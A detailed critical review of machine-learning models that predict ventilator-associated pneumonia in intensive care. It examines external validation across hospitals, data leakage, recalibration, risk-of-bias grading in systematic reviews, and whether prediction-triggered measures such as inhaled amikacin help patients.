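Even within one hospital, the stroke model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 69% over three years, and its specificity fell from 59% to 52%. These figures imply that it flagged 70 of the 118 later patients and that 44 of those 70 had VAP. That is a PPV of 63%, in a group where 54% had VAP. The records also changed. The median number of invasive lines recorded on the first day of ventilation fell from two to zero, although doctors are unlikely to have stopped placing lines in such sick patients. The median number of suctioning procedures, one of the model's seven inputs, fell from four to three.

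*Interpretable machine learning model for predicting major adverse kidney events* covers a different illness but has a better design. Researchers developed the model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on the multi-hospital eICU database and on patients from a hospital affiliated with Southwest Medical University in China.

### Why a database of many hospitals is not enough

A team can use a multi-hospital database to test a model in held-out hospitals only if it splits the data by hospital. If the team splits the data by patient, every large hospital has patients in both the training and test sets, and the model can gain accuracy by using features that identify a patient's hospital.

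Suppose a database contains 1,000 ventilated patients from each of two hospitals, and the VAP label applies to 30% of patients in one and 5% in the other. A model that predicted risk from the hospital alone would have an AUROC of 0.72, because 300 of the 350 cases, but only 700 of the 1,650 other patients, come from the hospital with more VAP. In a third hospital, the same model would do no better than chance. A model could distinguish the hospitals without being given their names, because routine ventilator settings or missing laboratory tests can identify a hospital almost as well. Calculating the AUROC separately within each hospital would reveal this problem.

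*VAP risk index* (Samadani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covered 57,944 patients from many US hospitals. Its XGBoost model predicted VAP a day ahead with an AUROC of about 0.76. The study's full title also mentions "hospital phenotyping", but sorting hospitals into types is different from testing a model in hospitals it has never seen. It is unclear whether the team kept whole hospitals out of training. Unless it did, the 0.76 is an internal result from many hospitals and does not show how well the model would perform in a new one.

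A follow-up from the same research group at Philips suggests a split by patient. Harvey, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Early Detection*, used the eICU database to compare the VAP model with a model for all hospital-acquired infections. They kept each patient's data within one set but do not describe doing the same for each hospital's data. They also moved a fifth of the test patients into the training set because they expected the test patients to differ too much from the others.

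Harvey and colleagues tried two ways to keep the models from using missing values as a predictor. In one, they filled each gap with a random value from around the middle of the normal range. In the other, they selected training patients so that temperature was missing equally often in cases and non-cases.

| Model | Missing values | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAP | Filled with normal values | 0.75 | 0.72 |
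| VAP | Balanced between cases and non-cases | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| All infections | Filled with normal values | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| All infections | Balanced between cases and non-cases | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The VAP model with filled-in values looked slightly better on validation patients but clearly worse on test patients. Hours on the ventilator strongly influenced its predictions, which Harvey and colleagues attribute to selection bias. Relying on such a shortcut can improve predictions for familiar patients but worsen them for others. The 0.81 still does not show how well the model would perform in a new hospital, because the test group contained only patients who met both models' entry rules. These rules excluded anyone who had a culture or a treatment antibiotic in the first 48 hours in intensive care, and Harvey and colleagues consider the excluded patients harder to predict.

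The model for all infections failed although the database was the same. Only 1% of the patients in its own cohort were on a ventilator, whereas all the test patients were. Its AUROC probably fell further because the team had matched ventilated patients with and without VAP for length of stay, so the model could no longer use that predictor, which it had relied on.

### What changes between one hospital and the next

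Some differences between hospitals damage the ranking of patients, some damage calibration, and many damage both.

| What changes | Effect on ranking | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| VAP rate, while cases and non-cases look the same as before | None | All risks too low or too high |
| Patient mix, while the same inputs still mean the same risk | Better if patients vary more, worse if they are more alike | None |
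| Diagnostic habits | Usually worse | Wrong |
| Test ordering | Worse if the model uses it | Wrong |
| Routine ventilator settings | Worse for tree models | Wrong |
| Measurement units | Worse; an input may become useless | Wrong |
| Missing data | Usually worse | Often wrong |

If a new hospital differs only in having a higher VAP rate, every patient's log-odds of VAP should rise by the same amount, logit(new rate) − logit(old rate), where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Between a unit with 11.6% VAP and one with 30%, the difference is 1.18. If a model from the first unit gave a patient in the second a 20% risk, the patient's actual risk would be 45%. The ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the PPV at a given threshold would change.

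A model's PPV can vary widely between groups of patients. *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* reports tests of an XGBoost model for a clotting disorder in sepsis on three groups. The AUROCs were 0.93, 0.86 and 0.83, and the PPVs were 89%, 86% and 41%. The PPV, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 58%, 73% and 26% of the patients had the disorder. Specificity also fell, from 85% in one group to 52% in another, so the lower rate of the disorder only partly explains the 41% PPV.

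A model's AUROC can be lower in a unit where all the patients are similar, even if the risks it predicts are correct. In a unit where everybody has a brain injury, for example, the model can no longer raise its AUROC by ranking brain-injured patients above the rest. A lower AUROC therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned something false.

When a hospital diagnoses VAP differently, the outcome the model has to predict changes. Definitions vary even among randomised trials. *Unravelling the complexity of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2024), a review of such trials, found 38 combinations of diagnostic criteria and nine definitions of "ventilator-associated". A hospital that diagnoses more mild cases will have a higher VAP rate, and its cases will look more like its other patients, which makes it harder for the model to rank patients by risk.

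*Test ordering.* A model that learned from selective culture orders will overrate the risk of every patient in a unit that takes samples routinely.

Suppose staff in the new unit set PEEP 3 cm of water higher for every patient. A logistic regression with a straight-line effect for PEEP would add the same amount to every score, so its calibration would get worse but it would still rank patients in the same order. A tree that splits at 8 cm of water would move some patients from the low-pressure side to the high-pressure side, where they would get the same score as patients with much worse lungs. Boosted trees would therefore lose some of their ability to rank patients, in addition to becoming less well calibrated.

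If the new hospital never records a measurement, all its patients follow XGBoost's default branch at every split that uses it, so the measurement can no longer separate them. The hospital may also record a measurement more often or less often than in the training data, which changes the minimum, maximum and latest values that the model receives.

The Tarragona team recorded C-reactive protein in milligrams per decilitre, but many laboratories report it in milligrams per litre. Without conversion, a modest level of 30 mg/L would enter the model as 30 mg/dL, which is above the median of 21.7 mg/dL (217 mg/L) for Tarragona patients with VAP.

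### A high AUROC with two of 16 cases detected

Unit problems may have affected a LightGBM model included here for comparison, which predicts infection with drug-resistant bacteria rather than VAP. In *Construction and internal–external validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it on ICU patients in Boston with a severe flare-up of chronic lung disease. They tested it on 324 patients at a hospital in Jiangsu, China, 16 of whom had a resistant infection.

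The model's AUROC in Jiangsu was 0.926, but it detected only two of the 16 cases (a sensitivity of 0.125) and raised 12 false alarms. The AUROC and sensitivity can both be correct only if the 14 missed cases had predicted risks just below the alarm threshold and, on average, ranked above at least 95% of the other patients without an alarm. In that case, a lower threshold would have fixed the model's low sensitivity.

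There are good reasons to doubt the 0.926, however. The paper compares seven of the eight inputs between the Jiangsu patients with and without resistant infection, and none differed significantly. The average haemoglobin was 11.0 grams per decilitre in Boston and 130.7 grams per litre in Jiangsu, and the paper does not say whether the team converted the values before running the model. The average oxygen saturation in the Jiangsu data was 24%, which is impossible for living patients, so that column probably contained something else. The abstract gives a sensitivity of 71.1%, but no whole number of detected cases out of 16 gives that percentage. The account of the external test also discusses the need for invasive ventilation as if that were the outcome.

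The AUROC alone would not have shown any of these problems. A hospital reading such a study should also look for the number of cases detected and missed at a threshold the team fixed beforehand, and for a table comparing each input between the two sites.

### External tests of pneumonia models

In *Predicting nosocomial pneumonia of patients with acute brain injury*, the XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.956 on its own training patients, so this is not an external result. On the validation patients, its AUROC was 0.820, lower than the 0.883 that a random forest and AdaBoost each achieved. The study covers all hospital-acquired pneumonia, not only VAP.

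The team collected data on 280 patients from two hospitals in Jiangsu, 67 of them with pneumonia, and split them into 196 for training and 84 for validation. The paper also describes an external set from three hospitals, one of which, Jiangsu Provincial People's Hospital, had also supplied training patients. It doesn't give the external set's size or dates, and it has one column of validation results, which the text sometimes calls external. If those results come from the 84 patients, about 20 had pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval around 0.820 is roughly ±0.12.

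The XGBoost model's other validation figures do not fit its AUROC. Its reported precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) are both 0.96. If both refer to patients with pneumonia, and no more than half of the validation patients had it, the AUROC must be at least 0.92, which is higher than the reported value. The precision and recall may instead be averages over patients with and without pneumonia, which would make them much less impressive.

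The five inputs include the number of days a patient spent on antibiotics, on a ventilator and with a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck). The team does not report stopping these counts when pneumonia began. If it counted whole stays, including days after pneumonia began, testing in another hospital would not reveal this leakage, because the same counting rule would apply there. The problem would appear in live use, because the team built a platform that predicts risk every day. On a patient's third day, the platform can only use the days so far, which are far fewer than the totals the model would have learned from.

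Miao, Li and Peng (2025), in *Development and validation of a predictive model for ventilator-associated pneumonia*, tested a VAP model in an independent hospital, although it was a logistic regression. They fitted it to 807 patients in MIMIC-IV with cardiogenic shock (the heart cannot pump enough blood to the organs), 112 of whom had VAP. The AUROC was 0.798 on the training patients and 0.783 on 90 patients from a hospital in Hefei, China.

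The small drop is weak evidence that the model works in other hospitals, because two of its four inputs are the total time on the ventilator and the total length of stay in intensive care. Pneumonia lengthens both in Hefei as much as in Boston, so the leakage affects the results from both hospitals. The paper also describes including only patients ventilated for more than 48 hours, yet a quarter of the 807 had 31 hours or less. These patients are very unlikely to have VAP, and the duration of ventilation makes them easy to identify. The Hefei group was also small. If 14% of its patients had VAP, as in Boston, it contained about 12 cases, and the interval around 0.783 is about ±0.16.

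In the largest test, Kobes, Dorken-Gallastegi and colleagues (2024, *Predicting nosocomial pneumonia risk in level-1 trauma patients*) applied an older model by Croce and colleagues to trauma patients in a national US registry. The model is a close comparison for the boosted VAP models because it was originally designed to predict pneumonia after injury. Its AUROC was 0.84 for all hospital-acquired pneumonia among 180,601 patients admitted in 2013–2015, and 0.92 for VAP among 721,630 patients admitted in 2017–2019.

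The model may not be better at predicting VAP than other pneumonia. Only 0.7% of the later patients had VAP, and the median patient was fully conscious, so most of them had probably never needed a ventilator. Severely injured patients are more likely to be ventilated, so a model can reach a high AUROC by separating them from the rest. Predicting VAP among ventilated patients alone would be much harder. The change of outcome also affects calibration, because 4.4% of the earlier patients had hospital-acquired pneumonia of any kind, and risks that were right for that outcome would be about six times too high for VAP.

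Kobes and colleagues report that recalibration improved both the calibration of the lower predicted risks and the model's discrimination. Discrimination depends on how the model ranks patients by risk, and applying the same increasing function to every predicted risk cannot improve that ranking. They must therefore have changed something else in the model, such as the weights of individual inputs.

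| Model | Relation of test patients to training patients | AUROC in development | AUROC in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, random forest | Later patients, same hospital | 0.776 | 0.644 |
| Meng, eight-variable score | Later patients, same hospitals | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| Harvey, XGBoost | Same database, split by patient | 0.73–0.75 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Brain injury, XGBoost (all hospital pneumonia) | Unclear; one hospital in both sets | 0.956 (training) | 0.820 |
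| Miao, logistic regression | Independent hospital | 0.798 (training) | 0.783 |
| Croce model, tested by Kobes | National registry | – | 0.92 |

No published study appears to have tested an unchanged boosted-tree VAP model in an independent hospital using inputs known before the infection. All the tests in the table used past records, and *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* found no prospective use among the VAP studies it reviewed.

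### Two boosted models that moved

Boosted models for other outcomes give some idea of what to expect. Pacmed Critical is a commercial tool that predicts whether a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. Its developers trained it at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78. De Hond, Kant and colleagues tested it at another Dutch university hospital, in Leiden (*Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, 2023).

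| Version | AUROC on Leiden patients from 2018–2019 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Amsterdam model | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Retrained on Leiden data from 2011–2015 | 0.79 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Retrained on Leiden data from 2011–2017 | 0.79 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Retrained on all Leiden data, with cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |

The two hospitals had patients of similar age, sex and weight, and similar proportions received drugs to support blood pressure. But Leiden had more planned surgery (47% of admissions compared with 36%) and shorter stays, and the hospitals used different record systems. De Hond and colleagues suspect that differences in the inputs and in care caused the drop but could not identify which ones.

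Retraining restored the AUROC, but the Leiden team also added inputs, including the admitting specialty and more measures of severity, so part of the gain may have come from those. The retrained model had a higher net benefit than the Amsterdam model even after the team had recalibrated the Amsterdam model's risks (about 0.015 against 0.010 at a threshold of 10%). Its overall AUROC was good but differed greatly between patient groups, at 0.79 for surgical patients and 0.62 for internal medicine patients, though the internal medicine estimate had a wide interval of 0.44 to 0.79.

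In *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) tested a gradient-boosting model from the Mayo Clinic on MIMIC-IV without retraining it. The model uses the first six hours of data from patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital to predict death or the need for advanced breathing support. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.713 to 0.689, but its predicted risks were badly wrong. When it predicted a 40% risk, the actual risk was close to 70%, and it overestimated the risk for low-risk patients.

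The outcome was more common in Boston (31.6% compared with 25.2%). That alone would have made all the predicted risks too low, but the predicted risks also differed too little between patients. The model's 30% threshold was meant to ensure that at least 85% of patients without an alarm would stay free of the outcome; in Boston, 84.2% did. The published interval around the accuracy, 0.600 to 0.611, needs checking because it is less than half the width expected for 4,622 patients.

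### Recalibrating and refitting

Gyimah and colleagues repaired the risks with logistic recalibration, which corrects each predicted risk p by

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

where p′ is the new risk. The hospital estimates a and b from its own patients with known outcomes, by fitting the line used to summarise a calibration plot. If only the VAP rate differs, b can stay at 1 and a corrects the overall level. A b below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle, and a b above 1 spreads them out.

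As a rough illustration based on the published example, suppose a predicted risk of 40% should have been 70%, and a predicted 20% was about right. In the formula, a would then be 1.77 and b would be 2.28.

| Predicted risk in the new hospital | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 40% | 70% |

As long as b is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. De Hond and colleagues instead used isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps rather than one curve. It can correct more irregular errors, but it needs data from more patients and gives everyone on the same step the same predicted risk.

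Recalibration is enough if the model still ranks patients well and its errors follow a simple curve. The hospital needs to refit the model on local data if the ranking has worsened, if the predicted risks are right for one group of patients and wrong for another, or if the hospital does not record an important input. Before refitting, it should rule out wrong units and wrongly matched columns, which are easier to fix. It should also check that a locally trained model does better, as in Leiden. If it doesn't, the local patients may be harder to tell apart.

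Both steps need enough cases. A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 cases. At the VAP rate of 11.6% that Berrueta and colleagues found in Tarragona, this would require about 860 ventilated patients (100 / 0.116).

| Share of patients with VAP | Patients needed for 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 9.8% (Italian registry) | 1,020 |
| 11.6% (Tarragona) | 862 |
| 17.1% (11 European countries) | 585 |
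| 30% (pooled studies) | 333 |

The Tarragona unit had about 250 eligible patients a year, so it would need roughly three and a half years to collect 100 cases. With 100 cases and 762 other patients, the interval around an AUROC of 0.80 would still be about ±0.05, too wide to detect a modest drop. The interval for a, the overall level of risk, would be at best about ±0.2, which leaves the odds uncertain by a little over 20% in either direction.

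A small hospital can recalibrate a model but can hardly train a good one by itself, because refitting takes far longer. The Tarragona models were trained on 251 cases. A unit of that size sees about 29 a year, so it would need almost nine years to collect as many. By then, changes in treatment and recording would have made the oldest data less relevant.

### One portable model or many local ones?

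Researchers disagree about whether to aim for one model that works everywhere or to train a separate model on each hospital's own patients. The Leiden result favours local training. de Hond and colleagues also cite two models that performed better in other hospitals after local retraining. The AUROC rose from about 0.60 to 0.90 for a model predicting hospital admission, and from 0.59 to 0.90 for an X-ray model for collapsed lungs. They also refer to *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, a 2020 article by Futoma and colleagues. On this view, a hospital needs good predictions for its own patients and gains nothing from a model's performance elsewhere, so local habits are useful information for as long as they last.

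The case for a portable model is partly practical. de Hond and colleagues concede that tailored models take a lot of work to develop and maintain, which limits how widely hospitals can use them. Every retrained version is a new model that needs its own testing, and a unit with 29 cases a year can't test it properly. A portable model can undergo one large evaluation across many hospitals. The Mayo Clinic model shows that a model can rank patients by risk almost as well in a new setting, with recalibration correcting the predicted risks, although its AUROC was modest to begin with.

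Hospitals disagree more about whether a patient has VAP than about whether a patient has died or been readmitted. A model retrained on local labels will learn which patients the local doctors tend to diagnose, and its AUROC against those labels will rise even if it has become no better at detecting pneumonia. A gain from 0.72 to 0.79 would therefore be weaker evidence that local training helps for VAP than it is for readmission. To find out whether detection had improved, clinicians would have to review a sample of cases from both hospitals using one agreed definition of VAP.

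For most units, it is more realistic to start with a model trained in many hospitals, preferably on measurements such as temperature and oxygen needs rather than on test orders. The unit can then check how well the model ranks patients by risk, recalibrate the predicted risks, and refit the model only if the ranking is poor and there are enough cases. Federated learning is a compromise in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records, though de Hond and colleagues mention it only as a promising technique.

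Researchers could use the eICU database to compare recalibrating a VAP model with retraining it. They could set aside a group of the larger hospitals, train a model on the rest, and test it unchanged in the hospitals they set aside. They could then recalibrate the model in each of those hospitals and, where there are enough cases, retrain it on increasing numbers of local cases. Testing every version on the same later patients would show how many local cases a hospital needs before retraining works better than recalibration.

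## What systematic reviews conclude about the studies

Several teams have systematically reviewed and graded studies of VAP prediction models. Those that used a formal grading tool rated every study at high or unclear risk of bias. Some of these teams still concluded that the models perform very well, based on pooled AUROCs that mix different labels, tasks and patient groups.

### How reviewers grade a study

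The standard tool is PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool), a list of 20 questions from 2019. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 34 questions that apply equally to regression and machine learning. Risk of bias is the risk that a reported score, such as an AUROC, differs systematically from the model's true performance. A small test set makes the score less precise, which widens its confidence interval, but does not necessarily bias it. Reviewers also judge applicability, which is whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use.

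The questions fall into four domains. The table applies some of these questions to the 24-hour Tarragona model, as an illustration rather than a published rating.

| Domain | Some of the questions | 24-hour Tarragona model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Are the data source, design and exclusions appropriate? | Probably yes. The team used routine records of one unit's ventilated patients. |
| Predictors | Did the team assess the inputs in the same way for everyone? | No. It counted back from the diagnosis for patients with VAP and from the end of ventilation for the rest. |
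| Outcome | Did the assessors judge the outcome without knowing the inputs? | No. Doctors diagnosed VAP knowing the patient's temperature and secretions. |
| Analysis | Were there enough cases? Did the team avoid leakage and report calibration? | Partly. The test set had only 63 cases, and the paper does not report calibration. |

A "no" signals a possible problem, and reviewers have to decide whether it is serious enough to put the whole domain at high risk. The "no" for predictors would probably be enough here, because that problem could explain much of the AUROC of 0.90.

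The "no" for outcome is harder to weigh, because doctors have to examine the patient to diagnose pneumonia. The 2019 questions, listed in *Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement*, include whether the outcome definition excludes the predictors. If that question is applied strictly, almost any VAP label based on clinical signs would fail it when the model uses the same signs.

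PROBAST+AI also has reviewers rate the quality of a model's development separately from the risk of bias in its evaluation, so a badly built model can still have a trustworthy test result. For example, if a team balanced its training data, reviewers rating the development ask whether it then recalibrated the model. When rating the evaluation, they ask whether the team left the test data unbalanced. The Tarragona team left its test set unbalanced but does not mention recalibration, so its model would clearly pass only the evaluation question.

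### A checklist for reporting

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, including how and when the researchers assessed the outcome, how they handled missing data and how they chose any threshold. The checklist does not prescribe methods, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for appraising quality. A paper could satisfy it even if its model uses total length of stay, which causes leakage, as long as the paper reports that predictor.

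Reporting still affects bias ratings, because reviewers can only judge what a paper describes. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a complication of pregnancy, kept the 2019 PROBAST partly because many of its older studies did not report safeguards against leakage or the tuning of settings. The newer tool would mostly have measured this underreporting. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for completeness of reporting, which reviewers of VAP models could use alongside a bias rating.

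### What the reviews found

*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction models in ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Frondelius, Atkova and colleagues, 2021) included 20 of the 2,052 studies its search identified. Fourteen of the 20 tested whether exhaled breath could reveal existing pneumonia. Two analysed the text of patient reports, and only four used demographic and clinical data.

In 2024, Frondelius and colleagues published a second review, limited to machine learning in ventilated adults. They reviewed ten models and assessed their technological readiness, meaning how far each had moved from an idea towards routine use. All ten were static, and the team called for models that update the risk as a patient's condition changes.

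*Prediction models for the risk of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 52 models from 34 studies. *Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia Prediction Models Based on AI* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a scoping review, which maps a field without necessarily grading the studies. All 11 studies it includes had only internal validation, and none addressed how staff would use the final model in practice.

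The most recent of these reviews, *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, covers all hospital infections and includes three studies of VAP.

| Review | Search or publication | Included | AUROC for VAP | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frondelius, first review | Published 2021 | 20 studies | Mostly breath tests | All high or unclear |
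| Frondelius, second review | Published 2024 | 10 models | 0.88 pooled (0.82–0.94) | All high or unclear |
| Li | Searched to 6 March 2024 | 34 studies, 52 models | 0.80 pooled (0.78–0.83), 33 models | All high |
| Zhang, Yang | Searched 12–16 January 2024 | 11 studies | 0.86 average, range 0.76–0.98 | Not rated |
| 2026 scoping review | Searched 1 February 2026 | 39 studies, 3 on VAP | Best results 0.85–0.98 | No formal tool |

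None of these reviews used PROBAST+AI. All but the 2026 review appeared before that tool did, and the 2026 review judged its studies narratively because they were so varied. Baddal, Taner and Uzun Ozsahin (2024) covered 162 studies in a broader review, *Harnessing of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis and Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections*. Two reviewers assessed the risk of bias but did not name the tool they used.

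### When every study gets the same grade

A rating of "high" for every study is a serious warning, but it does not help a hospital choose between models. The random forest of Liang and colleagues, one of the sounder designs, could receive the same overall grade as a model that uses the total length of stay. The grade also does not show how far a score is from the truth.

Risk-of-bias ratings for each domain are more informative than overall ratings. *Risk prediction models for extubation failure in critically ill patients*, a review of models that predict whether a patient will cope without the breathing tube, gives them for 14 studies. The risk of bias was high for the analysis in 12 studies, for the choice of participants in nine and for the outcome in four. The review rated all 14 studies at high risk overall, including one that had two unclear domains and none at high risk.

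Review teams also apply the tools differently. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated a domain at high risk of bias if any question in it was answered "no" or "probably no". This rule is easy to reproduce but stricter than the guidance from Moons and colleagues, which allows for judgement. Under this rule, almost every VAP study that used a clinical diagnosis as its label would fail on the outcome domain alone.

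### What a pooled AUROC averages

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into a weighted average, which works well when the studies estimate roughly the same quantity. In the second review by Frondelius and colleagues, I² for the AUROC was 98.4%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results came from differences between the studies, including differences in their biases, rather than from chance.

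The confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.94 describes the uncertainty about the average. It does not show what a hospital should expect from another model. A prediction interval does, and its usual formula is

pooled AUROC ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t depends on the number of studies. If all ten models carried about equal weight, the published figures imply that τ is about 0.096 and SE about 0.031. With t = 2.31, the interval is 0.88 ± 0.23, or from about 0.65 to the maximum of 1. A new model could be nearly perfect or not much better than chance.

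The average also combines results from different tasks. For example, Giang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.799 for ventilated patients and 0.854 for all intensive care patients, and the mean of the two would describe neither group. Zhang, Yang and colleagues averaged ten AUROCs, including two from electronic noses, which are sensor arrays that detect existing pneumonia from breath. Leaving these two out lowers the average from 0.86 to 0.83.

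Each study also chose its own alarm threshold, so Frondelius and colleagues' pooled sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 90% may be a combination that none of the ten models can reach. The confidence interval for sensitivity, 45% to 98%, is too wide for the average to be of much use.

The pooled AUROC from Li and colleagues has a much narrower interval, but it combines 33 models from only 17 studies. Models from one study usually share the same patients, so their results tend to be too high or too low together. If the analysis treated the 33 models as independent, the true uncertainty could be up to about 40% larger, roughly ±0.035 instead of ±0.025.

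### Ten studies of one hospital

Separate studies can also share patients. Four of the 11 studies in the review by Zhang, Yang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, with 212, 470, 524 and 336 VAP cases. These add up to 1,542 cases but far fewer patients. The studies with 470 and 524 cases used the same billing code in the same database, so most of their cases are probably the same patients. The study with 336 cases included only 1,523 patients aged 65 or over, yet it had more cases than the 212 that Liang and colleagues found among patients of all ages, so the studies clearly identified VAP cases differently.

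Suppose ten teams each test a model on a random fifth of one database, and each AUROC has a confidence interval of ±0.05. The interval around their average is then

±0.05 × √[(1 + 9ρ) / 10]

where ρ is the correlation between the chance errors of any two studies. With ten separate databases, ρ would be 0 and the interval would be ±0.016. Any two random fifths of the same database share about a fifth of their patients, so ρ could be around 0.2. The interval would then be ±0.026, about what three or four independent studies would give.

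Ten overlapping studies on MIMIC still reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot reduce an error that they all share. All ten analyse the records of one Boston hospital, so they do not independently confirm that prediction works. If the testing and coding habits of that hospital's doctors raise every AUROC by 0.05, the average will also be 0.05 too high, and its narrow interval will make it look well established.

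Reusing one database lets researchers change the label or the choice of patients while the hospital stays the same, and so measure how much each choice matters. This is why the comparison between Giang's and Faucher's studies was informative. For a pooled estimate, reviewers would do better to combine only models with the same task and a similar label, count each database once, and report a prediction interval.

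### Conclusions that go further than the ratings

Li and colleagues write that the models have "relatively excellent performance" but that their development has a high risk of bias. Flaws in how a team builds a model often affect its measured performance, so the pooled 0.80 may be wrong for the same reasons that led to the poor ratings.

In the review's defence, a high risk of bias does not prove that a model's AUROC is too high. Bias can raise or lower it, and random errors in the label lower it. Li and colleagues also call for external validation. But the most common inputs in the 52 models they reviewed were the duration of ventilation, the length of the ICU stay and age. Where studies kept counting days of ventilation and ICU stay after the diagnosis, the AUROCs are almost certainly inflated.

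The second review by Frondelius and colleagues lists the same two durations among the inputs of the best-performing models and describes such care-related factors as preventable. Less time on a ventilator does reduce exposure to infection, but the models may have performed well because these inputs leaked information about the outcome.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that AI models predict VAP better than traditional methods and should become "indispensable tools". They excluded studies that used other methods, so their review cannot support this comparison. They make a similar claim in their introduction, citing the first review by Frondelius and colleagues, who had rated every study at high or unclear risk of bias.

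The 2026 scoping review is more careful, concluding that the evidence is much stronger for technical accuracy than for clinical benefit. It warns that a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when an infection is uncommon. Its coverage is incomplete, however. The search ran to February 2026, but the three VAP studies it includes date from 2019 to 2021, so it leaves out the work of Liang, Samadani and Agard, among others.

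### A headline number without its task

The table in this otherwise cautious review misleadingly pairs Giang's AUROC of 0.854 with the 6,126 ventilated adults. That score came from the task covering all intensive care patients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues pair the same two numbers. Both reviews omit the time of prediction and the fact that the label was a billing code.

Giang's own abstract makes the mistake easy. The mistake would have been much less likely if the abstract had given the eligibility criteria, the outcome with its time horizon, and the number of participants and cases for both tasks. The TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts, published three years later, includes all of these items.

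The 2026 review also reports the 0.854 alongside an AUROC of 0.984 from breath sensors, which detected pneumonia caused by one species of bacteria. It concludes that AI may help staff recognise VAP earlier. But the breath-sensor result is not evidence of advance warning, because the sensors detected pneumonia that was already present.

The table by Zhang, Yang and colleagues also lists 598,066 positive outcomes among 1,438,035 patients in a US trauma database, a VAP rate of 42% that should have prompted a check. Kobes and colleagues found VAP in 0.7% of patients in a later national trauma registry, so the 598,066 outcomes are almost certainly something other than VAP.

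## Testing whether a prediction tool helps patients

A prediction helps a patient only if it leads staff to do something they would not otherwise have done and that action works. The reviews found many studies of predictive accuracy but hardly any of what happens after an alarm. Trials have tested several actions that an alarm could trigger, but they selected patients using simpler criteria than predicted risk.

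### Measures that every ventilated patient should get

The US guidance *Strategies to prevent ventilator-associated pneumonia, ventilator-associated events, and nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia* (Klompas, Branson and colleagues, 2022) recommends that staff caring for any ventilated adult keep sedation light, check every day whether the patient can breathe unaided, start exercise early, raise the head of the bed and brush the patient's teeth. Protocols for taking patients off the ventilator shorten ventilation by about a day on average. A prediction tool's alarm could remind staff of measures they have left out, but so could a daily checklist for every patient. No trial appears to have compared the two.

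Klompas and colleagues reserve other measures mainly for units where VAP remains common despite good basic care. One is a breathing tube with an extra channel that drains secretions from above the cuff. It reduced VAP by 44% in pooled trials but did not shorten ventilation. They advise it for patients likely to need more than 48 to 72 hours on the ventilator, but advise against replacing an ordinary tube with one. A VAP warning at hour 48 would therefore come too late to guide the choice of tube. Doctors need to predict how long the patient will need the ventilator before they intubate.

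In *Risk Factor Assessment and Predictive Modeling for Ventilator‐Associated Pneumonia*, Zhang and colleagues propose that a predicted risk above 35%, for example, should prompt staff to check the cuff pressure, take a culture and review the antibiotics. A pressure check is easy, but there is little evidence that controlling the pressure more closely helps. Klompas and colleagues cite two large trials in which automatic pressure control was no better than three manual checks a day at preventing VAP, reducing antibiotic use or saving lives.

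### Preventive antibiotics

Inhaled amikacin, an antibiotic, has stronger evidence. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a French trial enrolled 847 patients from 19 ICUs after 72 to 96 hours of ventilation and gave them amikacin or a placebo once a day for three days. VAP developed in 15% of the amikacin group and 22% of the placebo group. However, *Improving Outcomes in Nosocomial Pneumonia* notes that the drug did not shorten ventilation or reduce the need for other antibiotics, and preventing pneumonia should do both. Amikacin may partly have worked by killing bacteria in the upper airway, which would prevent positive cultures without preventing disease.

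Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) pooled this trial with three smaller ones in *Effect of nebulised inhalation of antibiotics on preventing ventilator-associated pneumonia*. The relative risk of VAP with nebulised antibiotics was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.93), and there was no clear difference in deaths. They rated the certainty as low because the result depended on which trials they included.

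All four trials selected patients by time on the ventilator, not by predicted risk. To estimate roughly what a model might add, suppose that 220 of 1,000 patients would develop VAP, amikacin prevents 30% of cases in any group, and the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%.

| Who gets amikacin | Courses | Cases prevented | Courses per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 66 | 15 |
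| Flagged patients | 310 | 46 | 7 |
| Patients without an alarm | 690 | 20 | 35 |

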